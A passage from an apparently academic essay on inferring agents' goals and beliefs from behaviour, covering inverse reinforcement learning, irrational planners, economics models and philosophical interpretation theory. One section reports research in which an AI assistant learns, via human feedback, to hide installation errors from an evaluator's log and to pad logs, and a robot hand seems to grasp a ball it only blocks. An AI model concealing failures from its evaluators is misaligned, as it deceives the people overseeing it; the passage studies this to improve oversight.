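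Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the state that follows an action, and argue that this brings out structure that the analyses by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues miss. Cao and colleagues had noted that this dependence adds nothing in a fixed environment, because only the average reward for each action affects the agent's choices there. Both points seem right, but the extra structure matters once the environment changes. Suppose that the door sticks one time in ten, and that going out has an average reward of 1.39. That average fits a dog that gets 1.54 for reaching the garden and nothing when the door sticks. It also fits a dog that gets nothing for reaching the garden and 13.9 for scratching at a stuck door. Nobody could tell these dogs apart from their behaviour while the door kept sticking at the same rate. If someone locked the door for good, the second dog would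 scratch at it almost all the time.

Even someone who only wants to imitate an agent may need to separate its goal from facts about how its body moves, if the imitation has to work in new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged robot. One imitation method learned a reward that mixed the two, and it failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of the robot's legs. Fu and colleagues' own method learned a reward and a potential separately and kept only the reward. Using that reward, the robot developed a new way of crawling. Their proof that the method finds the true reward applies only if the outcomes of actions are certain and the reward depends on the state alone. Outside those conditions, the separation is only approximate.

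### Assumptions in place of experiments

Often an observer cannot change the environment and has to assume something about the rewards instead. One option, which Ng and Russell took, is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. For the policy the dogs share, this singles out Echo's reward, up to a constant. The assumption can conflict with the evidence. If the dog went out 80% of the time but stayed in the garden only half the time, no reward of this sort would fit, because the garden would have to be both better than the kitchen and no better. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions under which such a reward exists and is unique. The assumption can also fit the evidence perfectly and still be false. If the dog is really Dash, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that the dog is Echo.

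Economists more often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, which Rawat and Rust call an anchor action. This supplies one number for each state, which is exactly what the policy leaves open. If we assume that staying put has a reward of 0 in both rooms, the formula gives a fourth dog, Gus, who gets 2.77 for going out and −2.77 for coming in, and who doesn't mind where he is otherwise. If the assumption is wrong, we will misjudge the dog's rewards even though our model fits its behaviour perfectly, and we may make false predictions. For example, Gus would try a locked door 94% of the time if his reward were for trying.

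Rawat and Rust stress this danger, but some anchors are easier to defend than others. They describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read serialised fiction online and have to pay for some episodes. Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing further from it. This assumption is plausible, and it lets them separate how much a reader enjoys an episode from how much she looks forward to the next one.

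Economists want to know the rewards so that they can predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, at a rate that has changed little, so past behaviour alone gives little idea of what a large tax cut would do. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish car owners want and used the estimates to simulate the effects of other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions.

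The dog example suggests when such predictions are safe. If a tax cut only made buying a car more attractive by a known amount, it would be like the treat in the table, and every reward function that fitted the original behaviour would give the same prediction. If it also changed how quickly used cars lost their value, it would be more like altering the door, and those reward functions could give different predictions. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who show that important classes of predictions hold even when the data don't fully determine the rewards.

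### When people discount differently

All the results so far assume that an agent multiplies its rewards by the same factor for every step of delay, which is called exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a large body of evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number. Only exponential discounting guarantees that an agent will never reverse its preference between two sequences of rewards merely because time has passed.

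In their example, a woman is deciding whether to join a gym. Suppose k is 1. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits one step later, and 0 for going home. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once she has joined and has to exercise, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

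Her behaviour depends on how she deals with this reversal. Skalse and Abate call her *resolute* if she sticks to her original plan of joining and exercising. If she is *naïve*, she joins because she expects to exercise, but then goes home. If she is *sophisticated*, she foresees that she wouldn't exercise and doesn't join. The same rewards lead to three different policies, so an observer has to know which of the three she is to infer her rewards.

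Even that may not be enough. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of agents who discount non-exponentially does not, in general, contain enough information about their rewards to work out which policy would be optimal. A small change to their example helps to show why. Suppose the woman is naïve, and compare her with another naïve woman who gets 1 from joining, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. At the gym, exercising is worth −1 to each of them. When they decide whether to join, joining is worth 1 to each of them, though the second woman values only the membership and doesn't intend to use it. They will therefore choose each option with the same probability, even if both choose with some noise.

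With exponential discounting, this could not happen. Exercising followed by its benefits would be worth −16 + 30β to the first woman at the gym, and β times as much one step earlier. Multiplying by β does not change the sign, so her choice at the gym would also show what she had wanted beforehand. With hyperbolic discounting, her choice at the gym can differ from what she wanted beforehand. Before joining, the first woman would welcome a friend's promise to make her exercise, while the second would rather the friend left her alone.

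## Inferring beliefs and goals at the same time

The calculations about Dash, Echo and the other dogs assumed that each dog knew where its actions would lead. Without this assumption, an observer has to infer both a dog's beliefs and its goals from the same behaviour, and needs some way to decide which parts of the behaviour to attribute to beliefs and which to goals.

### One policy, any beliefs

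An agent plans with the probabilities it believes, so let q(s′|s, a) be the agent's own estimate of where each action leads. With q in place of the true probabilities p, the reward formula becomes

r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ q(s′|s, a)V(s′).

The argument that the formula always works does not assume that p is correct. So for any beliefs q and any values V, the formula gives rewards that would lead an agent with those beliefs to follow exactly the policy we observed.

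The simplest choice is V = 0 in every state. The term containing the beliefs then disappears, leaving r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s). Rawat and Rust mention this reward function, with σ equal to 1, as a trivial estimate that perfectly fits any policy. It fits the policy whatever the agent believes, because an agent that values every state equally doesn't care where its actions lead. Dash, for example, likes choosing the garden but values being in either room equally, so he would go out 80% of the time even if he thought the door was locked or led to the cellar. If rewards can take any form, then, a single policy is no evidence about beliefs.

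The dog's policy consists of two numbers, the chance of choosing the garden from each room, but there are at least eight unknowns. Its rewards take four numbers, and its beliefs take another four, since for each action in each room the dog has some credence that it will end up in the garden. The discount factor may be unknown as well. Rawat and Rust use a count like this to show that, without further restrictions, nobody can work out preferences and beliefs from a policy alone.

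### Restrictions that make beliefs matter

Now suppose that the dog's reward depends only on which room it is in. A dog in the kitchen then gets the same immediate reward whatever it does, so only its prospects can explain its choice. If it chooses the garden 80% of the time, with σ = 1, then

β × [q(garden | go out) − q(garden | stay)] × [V(garden) − V(kitchen)] = log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

The first bracket is how much difference the dog thinks going out makes, and the second is how much more it values the garden than the kitchen. The policy now rules out some beliefs, because a dog that thought going out made no difference would go out only half the time. But the policy determines only the product of the two brackets, as in the umbrella example.

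Echo shares this policy with two new dogs, Hob and Ivy. As before, β is 0.5.

| | What the dog believes | Reward in kitchen / garden | Value of garden minus value of kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Each action works | 0 / 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Hob | The door sticks half the time | 0 / 4.16 | 5.55 |
| Ivy | Each action leads to the other room | 2.77 / 0 | −2.77 |

Hob is less confident than Echo that he will get through the door, but he likes the garden more. Ivy, like the person who took an umbrella in order to get wet, wants to be in the kitchen and believes that going out will keep her there.

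The policy does not determine how effective a dog thinks its actions are, but it allows some comparisons between rooms. If a dog chose the garden 80% of the time from the kitchen and 60% of the time from the garden, the right-hand side of the equation would be 1.39 in the kitchen and 0.41 in the garden. The dog must therefore think that its choice makes about 3.4 times as much difference in the kitchen as in the garden.

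We could rule Ivy out by assuming that a dog who has gone through a door many times knows where it leads. This is a modest form of charity. Rational expectations, the economists' assumption that beliefs are correct, also rules out Hob if the door works, which is a disadvantage if we want to find out whether the dog is mistaken.

Alternatively, we can find a situation where we already know what the dog believes. Suppose its owner props the door open, so that any dog can see that it leads to the garden and won't stick. Echo will still choose the garden 80% of the time, but Hob will now choose it 89% of the time and Ivy 20%. From these rates we can work out how much each dog likes the garden, and then use its behaviour with the ordinary door to infer what it believed then. Ramsey's coin similarly gave him one known credence to start from.

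This method assumes that the dog's goals stay the same when its beliefs change. If two dogs have the same goals, one can also help us interpret the other. Suppose two littermates like the garden equally, but one has used the door for years and the other is new to it. We can learn what both dogs want by watching the experienced one, and then work out what the newcomer believes about the door.

We can learn about the dog's rewards from a change in its behaviour even when we don't know exactly what it believes. If the dog stops going out as soon as it hears the lock click, and its goals haven't changed, it can't have the same rewards as Dash, because Dash's choices don't depend on his beliefs.

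People can also differ in the way that Echo and Ivy do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably has the better hand. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his manner that he has the tens. Both explanations fit her call, though they give her opposite desires and beliefs about this hand.

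We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how she decides. If she follows a procedure that estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants the money. If the procedure estimates her chances from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half, she wants Bob. They add that this works only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent, which is hard to determine in a human brain.

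### Planners and goals

In their main result, Armstrong and Mindermann let more than beliefs vary. They call whatever leads from a person's goals to her policy her *planner*, which includes how far ahead she looks, what she believes, and what mistakes she tends to make. Ivy's policy, for example, is what we would expect from a dog that knew exactly where the door led and wanted to be in the kitchen, but had a planner that made it do whatever served its goals worst.

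Suppose a woman misses the last bus home every Friday and has to pay for a taxi. Most of us would guess that she wants to catch the bus but underestimates how long she takes to say goodbye to her friends. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that three much stranger explanations always fit her behaviour equally well.

| | What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | To do exactly what she does | She always takes the best action |
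| Indifferent | Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
| Anti-rational | To avoid exactly what she does | She always takes the worst action |

We construct the fully rational explanation by giving a reward of 1 to whatever action she takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. For the anti-rational explanation, we change the 1 to −1 and suppose that she always chooses the action with the lowest reward. More generally, any reward function fits any policy, because we can suppose that the person's planner ignores her goals and produces that policy.

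Changing the environment doesn't help here, although it helped with Echo and Hob. Even if we knew what the woman would do in every possible city with every possible bus timetable, all three explanations would still fit. Propping the door open worked because we assumed that each dog would pursue its goal by a method we understood.

Even knowing exactly how an agent works may not be enough to identify its goals. In an informal post about the same result, Armstrong imagines a simple machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a button called X, and then keeps pressing a different one. Pressing X again switches it back. We might say that the machine wants to press its original button and X forces it to stop, or that it always wanted to press the other button and X frees it to do so. We might also say that X changes which button it enjoys pressing. The machine's full program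 is only a few lines long, and nothing in it favours one of these descriptions over the others.

### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, and the explanation that the woman misjudges her goodbyes may look simpler than the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

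If a planner and reward function fit the woman's policy, a program that contains both needs only a little extra code to calculate the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it. Each of the three strange explanations is just the policy in a different form, so a few more lines of code can produce any of them from the policy. This makes all three about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be.

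The sensible explanation is probably more complex, because it has to contain information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. To separate what people want from this bias, we would need to specify how strong the bias is for each person and each product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one of the answers.

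Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, but they do prove that reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves an explanation's complexity almost unchanged. If a planner and a reward function fit someone's behaviour, negating both gives another pair that fits it too, and the change takes only two minus signs. A preference for shorter programs might still slightly favour one pair, but which one could depend on the programming language. This seems too weak a reason for deciding whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

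The results don't depend much on how we measure simplicity. If we also count how long a program takes to run, the indifferent explanation is still about as simple as the policy. The other two can be as well, if we let the planner work directly with the code for the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because we could split the situations a person might face into two groups and use the indifferent explanation for one and the fully rational explanation for the other.

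### What a wrong guess could cost

An AI system that has to act for someone without knowing her goals risks making things much worse for her. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how bad this could be. They measure the harm by *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one.

Let D be the difference between the best and worst possible policies for the reward function that makes this difference greatest. If the system's policy is x below the best policy for this reward function, it is D − x above the worst. If the person's goals are the exact opposite, the worst policy becomes the best, and the system falls short of it by D − x. Either x or D − x must be at least half of D, so whatever the system does, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible.

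Every reward function fits the woman's behaviour when paired with some planner, so watching her doesn't rule this out. But the result concerns the worst case, and is no reason to think that she wants to miss the bus or that a system which assumed otherwise would probably harm her. How worried we should be depends on which assumptions about her planner we can justify.

### Are modest assumptions enough?

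Readers of Armstrong's post replied that sensible assumptions would rule out the strange explanations. One said that he had picked up a knife in his kitchen that morning and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this one observation was enough to reject both the anti-rational explanation, on which he wanted to stab himself, and the indifferent one, on which he didn't care. Another reader suggested requiring that a person's planner achieve her goals much better than random behaviour would.

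Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. But he thought that a great many others would remain, some of them simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all would take so much information that we would in effect be specifying the right one ourselves. A further comment raised the possibility that people are unwittingly making the future worse than if they had acted at random. An AI system designed on the assumption that people do better than random would then infer that they wanted this bad future.

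The readers seem right about the strangest explanations. We have very good reason to think that people mostly act for the sake of what they want, and a philosopher might add that a state that always led people away from its object wouldn't be a desire. Armstrong's reply is more convincing for explanations that differ less. The woman at the bus stop may misjudge her goodbyes, or she may enjoy the last half hour with her friends more than she minds paying for a taxi. She does much better than random on either explanation.

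Researchers have tried to make such assumptions precise. In work cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and colleagues (2015) inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as failing to look far ahead. They showed that treating all mistakes as random noise can fail, because someone who makes the same mistake every time looks like someone who wants the result, as in the example of the woman and the bus. "Inferring Reward Functions from Demonstrators with Unknown Biases" (2019) began with a planner that makes only random mistakes and adapted it to fit the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. It also explored learning the planner from examples where the goals are known. Armstrong and Mindermann call the attempt to adapt a planner a promising first try.

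We constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and our judgements often agree. Given their result, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about goals and rationality that we didn't learn just by watching behaviour.

An experiment by Chris Baker and colleagues, reported in "Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing" (2017), suggests what some of these assumptions are. They showed people animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus where a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck might be parked. In one, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to eat at the Korean one. People tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, though no Mexican truck ever appears.

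Suppose that Korean food is worth 6 to him and Mexican food 10, and that the detour subtracts 2. Mexican food is then worth 4 more to him than Korean, so the detour is worthwhile only if 4 times his credence that the Mexican truck is there exceeds 2, which requires a credence above 0.5. If Mexican food were worth 14 to him, a credence above 0.25 would be enough. We can infer the order of his preferences quite clearly from his path, but we get only a lower limit on the product of his credence and the extra value of Mexican food. We can learn this much because we assume that he wants lunch, doesn't like walking for its own sake, and can't see through buildings.

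Baker and colleagues compared people's judgements with those of a computer model that made similar assumptions and inferred the student's beliefs and desires together. The judgements were close to the model's, and closer for desires than for beliefs. This is good evidence about how people interpret others, but it doesn't show that their interpretations are correct, because the student was an animated figure with no beliefs or desires.

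### Fixing the goal to find the beliefs

Inference is much easier when we already know either the agent's beliefs or its goals. IRL usually takes the beliefs as known and infers the goals, but we can also do the reverse. Anderson and colleagues (2025), cited by Rawat and Rust, do this for professional tennis players. They assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and use where players aim their serves at each score to infer how players think serve direction affects their chance of winning.

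If a player cares only about winning the game, and at a particular score she serves wide more often than down the middle, she presumably thinks serving wide gives her a better chance. Assuming this goal rules out the explanation that she just likes serving wide. But there are still more possible beliefs than choices to infer them from, so Anderson and colleagues also have to restrict the form of the beliefs. Their assumption about the goal is plausible for professionals, though a tired player might also want to save energy.

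Richens and colleagues prove a more general result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of simple goals with limited regret, it must have learned an accurate model of how its environment works. An observer who knows the agent's policy for each goal can then extract this model. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the model must be.

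If we can give a robot any goal we like, we can use its choices to find out how likely it thinks a door is to open when pushed. We ask it to press one of two buttons and then push the door 100 times. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens k times or fewer. The robot should press the button it thinks is more likely to lead to success. If it switches from left to right when we raise k to about 70, it is acting as if each push has about a 70% chance of opening the door. Success is worth the same either way, so only its beliefs can explain the choice. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to less predictable settings where an agent doesn't observe everything.

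This method suits a machine that accepts instructions better than a dog. It also assumes that the agent pursues the goal we give it. If the robot had a hidden preference for the left button, we would overestimate its confidence that the door would open. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the problem of inferring beliefs and goals together, because the observer has to know the goals before extracting the model.

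### Interpreting human feedback

A similar problem arises when people train AI systems by judging the systems' behaviour. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, evaluators compare pairs of results, and a computer infers what they value from their choices, usually assuming that they know what the system has done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when evaluators lack this knowledge.

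In the main example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If an installation fails and the evaluator sees no error, she may think the assistant never attempted it and prefer this log to one with an error message. A training method that takes her preference at face value will reward hiding errors. In another example, the evaluator is too suspicious of short logs, so the assistant learns to produce long ones that she would rather not read.

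Lang and colleagues ask whether we could avoid these mistakes if we knew what the evaluator believed on seeing each log. We could then infer from her choices the average value she places on the things that might have happened, weighted by how likely she thinks they are. But this average doesn't always determine the individual values. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. If the evaluator thinks the two equally likely, she will give the same feedback whether she values them at 5 and 5 or at 0 and 10, since both average 5. Lang and colleagues prove that the only things left unknown are a constant and any changes in value that cancel out in this way for everything she might see.

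Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four simple cases with a simulated evaluator. The standard method did not learn the best policy in any of them, while a method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account learned it in three. In one of those three, her feedback was also compatible with values that would have led to a different policy, and the researchers attributed this success to luck. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors about her beliefs lead to only small errors about her values.

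An evaluator can't realistically have a credence in every possible sequence of events inside a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes her beliefs in terms of broader features of what the system did. It discusses an earlier case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and gave positive feedback. If we know that an evaluator made this mistake, we can treat her feedback as approval of grasping and reward the robot for grasping.

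Whether we can recover all her values depends on how varied her beliefs are. Suppose she cares about whether the robot grasps the ball and whether it avoids knocking over a cup. If she thinks that every video she sees shows both or neither, we can learn only the combined value of the two from her feedback. A video in which she thinks the robot grasped the ball but knocked over the cup would help us separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this condition. They also suggest using large AI models to represent evaluators' beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and includes no practical tests.

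### Attributing both at once

Daniel Dennett held that we can explain a system's behaviour by treating the system as if it had beliefs and desires, which he called taking the *intentional stance*. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) develops a mathematical version of this idea. An observer who knows how a system would respond to every sequence of inputs asks which beliefs and goals would make those responses the best possible. The paper takes no position on whether the system really has a mind.

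They attribute beliefs and goals together, as a single object they call a *teleo-environment*. A teleo-environment describes the environment the system supposedly believes it is in and the events that count as success there. The system's goal is to make it as likely as possible that success happens at least once. The environment it supposedly believes in may be completely unlike the real one.

Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, because we can always say that it thinks nothing it does affects its chance of success, in which case any behaviour is as good as any other. We can exclude this empty interpretation by requiring that the system's behaviour be the only best behaviour in the environment it believes in. McGregor and colleagues show that every system that never acts at random still has an interpretation that meets this requirement, and that no other system does.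 We can interpret a system that never acts at random as believing that it will lose all chance of success if it ever does anything other than what it in fact does. The behaviour of a system that sometimes acts at random is a mixture of fixed ways of behaving. If the mixture is one of the best behaviours, so is each of these, so the mixture is not the only best one.

The same behaviour usually has many other interpretations, which can be of very different kinds. In Jeffrey's decision theory, by contrast, a single formula relates all the credences and desirabilities that fit a person's preferences. Another difference is that McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour alone, whereas the representation theorems take the agent's preferences as given.

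Their treatment of learning shows how hard it can be to separate beliefs from goals. Suppose a woman wants to get a message to a friend who is at either a hotel or a station. She leaves it at the hotel, where she is 90% sure her friend is staying and will get it. She has time for one more call and rings the station, because if her friend is at the hotel, the friend already has the message and another call there would achieve nothing.

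An observer who considers only the second call might say that the woman wants to reach her friend and is certain her friend is at the station. Or he might say that she still thinks her friend is much more likely to be at the hotel, but cares about the call only if the message hasn't already arrived. She would make the same call under either description. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the beliefs he attributes to an ideally rational system by supposing that it has not yet succeeded, as in the first description, even if the system has no information about whether it has. They also prove that he can always redescribe the goal so that the beliefs change only in response to what the system observes, as in the second.

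McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine which interpretation is better or more natural. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does. They suspect that a method for choosing between interpretations will have to account for limits on what real agents can remember and work out.

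## Does individuating beliefs and desires together make them recoverable together?

McGregor and colleagues attribute beliefs and goals as a single object, but many such objects fit the same behaviour. This casts doubt on the idea that individuating beliefs and desires jointly makes them recoverable jointly. The idea is that if we can define belief and desire only by their relations to each other, to perception and to action, perhaps only one assignment of beliefs and desires stands in all those relations, and an interpreter who found it would recover both at once. Whether only one does depends on how a joint definition works.

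### Lewis's detective

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis considers a theory that introduces several new words at once. These words are understood only through the theory, while the rest of its vocabulary is already understood. Lewis writes the theory as one sentence and replaces each new word with a variable. Any ordered set of things that makes the resulting formula true is a *realization* of the theory. If there is exactly one realization, the new words name its members.

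Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates this with a detective explaining a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and X fired three shots through the French window. The story defines all three names together, since part of what makes someone X is what he did with Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

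But the story might be true of nobody, and then the names would name nothing, like "the moon of Venus". It might also be true of a second trio, Green, White and Scarlet, as well as of Plum, Peacock and Mustard. Lewis is inclined to say that the names would then name nothing either, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons.

Adding detail to the detective's story makes it less likely that a second trio will fit. If X saw Y give Z a candlestick while the three were alone in the billiard room at 9:17, no other trio could fit. But a more detailed story is also more likely to fit nobody. If Y went to the attic at 11:37 and the detective says 11:17, the story is strictly false of everyone. Lewis allows for small mistakes by letting the names apply to the trio that fits best, provided it fits closely enough and no other trio fits equally well.

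Lewis thought scientists could reasonably hope that a good theory would have only one realization. But he assumed they had a rich stock of words that people already understood, and he expected trouble for anyone who used only words for observable things. An interpreter who defines belief and desire using only words for behaviour is in much the same position.

### The exchange test

Consider again the woman who will pay at most 2 for an umbrella, and for whom a unit of money is worth the same in all weathers. We might try to define her credence in rain, x, and her loss from getting wet, y, by two clauses:

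1. x is between 0 and 1, and y is greater than 0.
2. She buys an umbrella at any price below x × y and at no price above it.

This definition is joint, since the only clause that connects either quantity with her behaviour mentions both. To test whether it also singles out one pair, we can replace a pair that satisfies it with another and check whether every clause remains true. Both clauses remain true when we replace a credence of 0.4 and a loss of 5 with a credence of 0.2 and a loss of 10, so the definition gives us no reason to prefer either pair, and we cannot tell from it what she believes or wants.

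Now suppose she has read a reliable forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.4, and we add to the definition a clause saying that a person who has read such a forecast has the credence it gives. Then only a credence of 0.4 together with a loss of 5 satisfies the definition. The new clause concerns belief alone, but it determines the desire too, because we already know the product of the credence and the loss.

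| Credence / loss | Fits her purchases | Matches the forecast exactly | Within 0.1 of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 / 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.2 / 10 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.8 / 2.5 | Yes | No | No |

The exact clause is too strict, since by definition nobody could then read a reliable forecast and remain a little gloomier than it warrants. If we instead require her credence to be within 0.1 of the forecast, slightly gloomy people can satisfy the definition, but we learn only that her credence is between 0.3 and 0.5 and her loss between 4 and about 6.7. As with the detective's story, a stronger definition is less likely to fit two pairs and more likely to misdescribe the person.

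Even if we knew her exact credence in rain, we would not know everything she wants. Suppose we add 100 to the utility of every consequence that occurs in the rain. If her credence in rain is 0.4, every act that doesn't affect the chance of rain gains 40 in expected utility, so her choices among these acts stay the same. A gardener who longs for rain may therefore pay as much for umbrellas as someone who dreads it. To tell them apart, we would need to see whether they would pay to make rain more or less likely.

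The forecast also helps only if we hold fixed what she takes it to mean. John Winnie gave a proof that no scientific theory has a unique realization, and Lewis replies that Winnie lets old words, such as "bigger than", apply differently to unobserved things. Our clause could fail in a similar way. If we may reinterpret the woman's experience along with her beliefs and desires, we can say that she took the forecast to give rain a probability of 0.2.

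Lewis's own definition is open to this move because it covers experiences as well as beliefs and desires, in what Elliott quotes him as calling a "package deal", which gives a rival interpretation more to vary. The package is still tied to what reaches her senses and how her body moves, so the rival interpretation has a lot to fit. If she reads "0.4" as 0.2, it must explain why she reads prices correctly and counts her change like everyone else. These connections make the exchange much harder, but defining the states jointly does not guarantee that they rule it out.

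One might also ask why the forecast belongs in the definition. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about theoretical definitions is that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong in them. Perhaps trusting reliable forecasts is part of having beliefs, or perhaps it is just something most people do. The answer may not matter much to an interpreter trying to work out what the woman believes, because a well-supported generalisation about people makes a credence of 0.2 unlikely even if the meaning of "belief" does not exclude it. So an interpreter can recover a belief using facts that are not part of what makes it that belief.

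### What could tie down a desire?

We can compare a credence that it will rain with how often it rains, but we have no similar measure of how bad it is to get wet. J. Robert G. Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) suggests one way to limit the desires we may attribute. Pautz's *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021) illustrates the proposal with Sally, an early human without language, who sees a ripe tomato and picks it.

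Williams begins with what Sally perceives and what she decides to do, which he explains by the biological functions of her inner states. He then looks for the beliefs and desires that make her most rational, in two senses. *Structural rationality* concerns how her attitudes fit together, for example whether she takes what she believes to be the means to her ends. *Substantive rationality* concerns whether she responds to the reasons she has. Suppose Sally sees something red and round and reaches for it. If she believed it was a chunk of mud and wanted to eat mud, her attitudes would fit together and explain why she reaches out. But what she sees gives her reason to believe that it is a tomato, so an interpretation on which she believes this makes her more substantively rational.

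Sally's perception is our main evidence that she believes she is picking a tomato, and once we know she believes this, a desire for mud no longer explains why she picks it. But perception is weaker evidence of what people think their actions will lead to. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (2021), Pautz imagines Lewis's Karl stepping out of the way of a flying rock. On a perverse interpretation, Karl wants the rock to hit him, believes that it is moving away, and thinks that stepping aside will magically bring it back. Karl's experience counts against the belief that the rock is moving away. Pautz, following Lewis, adds that it is unreasonable to want a rock to hit one's head.

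This raises the question of what makes a desire unreasonable. Pautz notes that Lewis later explained what is valuable in terms of what Karl and his community would desire to desire, and objects that this is circular. The circularity matters for the exchange test. If we reinterpret everyone in Karl's community as wanting rocks to hit them and wanting to have this desire, and adjust their beliefs to fit what they do, then being hit counts as valuable. A clause requiring reasonable desires is therefore still satisfied.

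Pautz proposes that conscious experiences provide reasons for desires as well as for beliefs. Someone in severe pain has a reason to want it to stop, and other things being equal, the correct interpretation will attribute that desire to her. On his view, whether she is in pain does not depend on which beliefs and desires we attribute to her, so she still has the reason if we exchange those attributions for others. This seems a promising way to determine what someone wants, but less so how strongly she wants it. The misery of standing in a wet coat gives the umbrella buyer a reason to want to stay dry, but it does not obviously make her loss 5 instead of 10.

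Pautz thinks Williams gives consciousness too small a role. On Williams's account, Sally has reason to believe something round is there because she is in a state whose biological function is to respond to round things. Pautz argues that her reason comes from how things appear to her, and that this depends on what happens in her brain, not on what her senses evolved to detect. A brain that came into existence by accident could have the same experiences, and so the same reasons, though none of its states would have a biological function. A follower of Lewis would find Pautz's alternative hard to accept, because Pautz takes consciousness of a colour or shape to be a relation that nobody can define in physical terms.

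In some cases, neither a person's evidence nor their experiences favour one belief-desire pair over another. Pautz describes a version of Karl who has no language but has a hidden mechanism that makes him wave his arms whenever exactly 167 shells lie before him. We could say that he believes there are 167 shells and wants to wave at 167, or equally that he mistakenly believes there are 168 and wants to wave at 168. Karl can see the difference between three shells and four, but 167 shells look the same to him as 168. Pautz concludes that Karl has no belief about the exact number. As in Lewis's treatment of "the moon of Mars", Karl has none of the proposed beliefs because too many candidates are equally good.

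### Three claims about belief and desire

Three claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that nobody could have beliefs without having any desires. The second is that the right evidence would narrow a person's beliefs and desires to a known class of pairs. The third and strongest is that exactly one pair is correct.

The claim that beliefs require desires allows every exchange of one belief-desire pair for another, since the person has both beliefs and desires before and after. It does rule out one of Armstrong and Mindermann's strange explanations, on which the woman who misses her bus wants nothing at all, but it doesn't help us find out what she wants.

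Peacocke's local holism requires only that nobody could have the concept of belief without the concept of desire. It does not commit him to a single correct credence for the umbrella buyer.

Davidson needs his interpreter to reach a known class of interpretations, which may have several members. But he needs a separate argument for his claim that these interpretations differ no more than temperature scales do, as we saw from the example of the possible pessimist at the urn.

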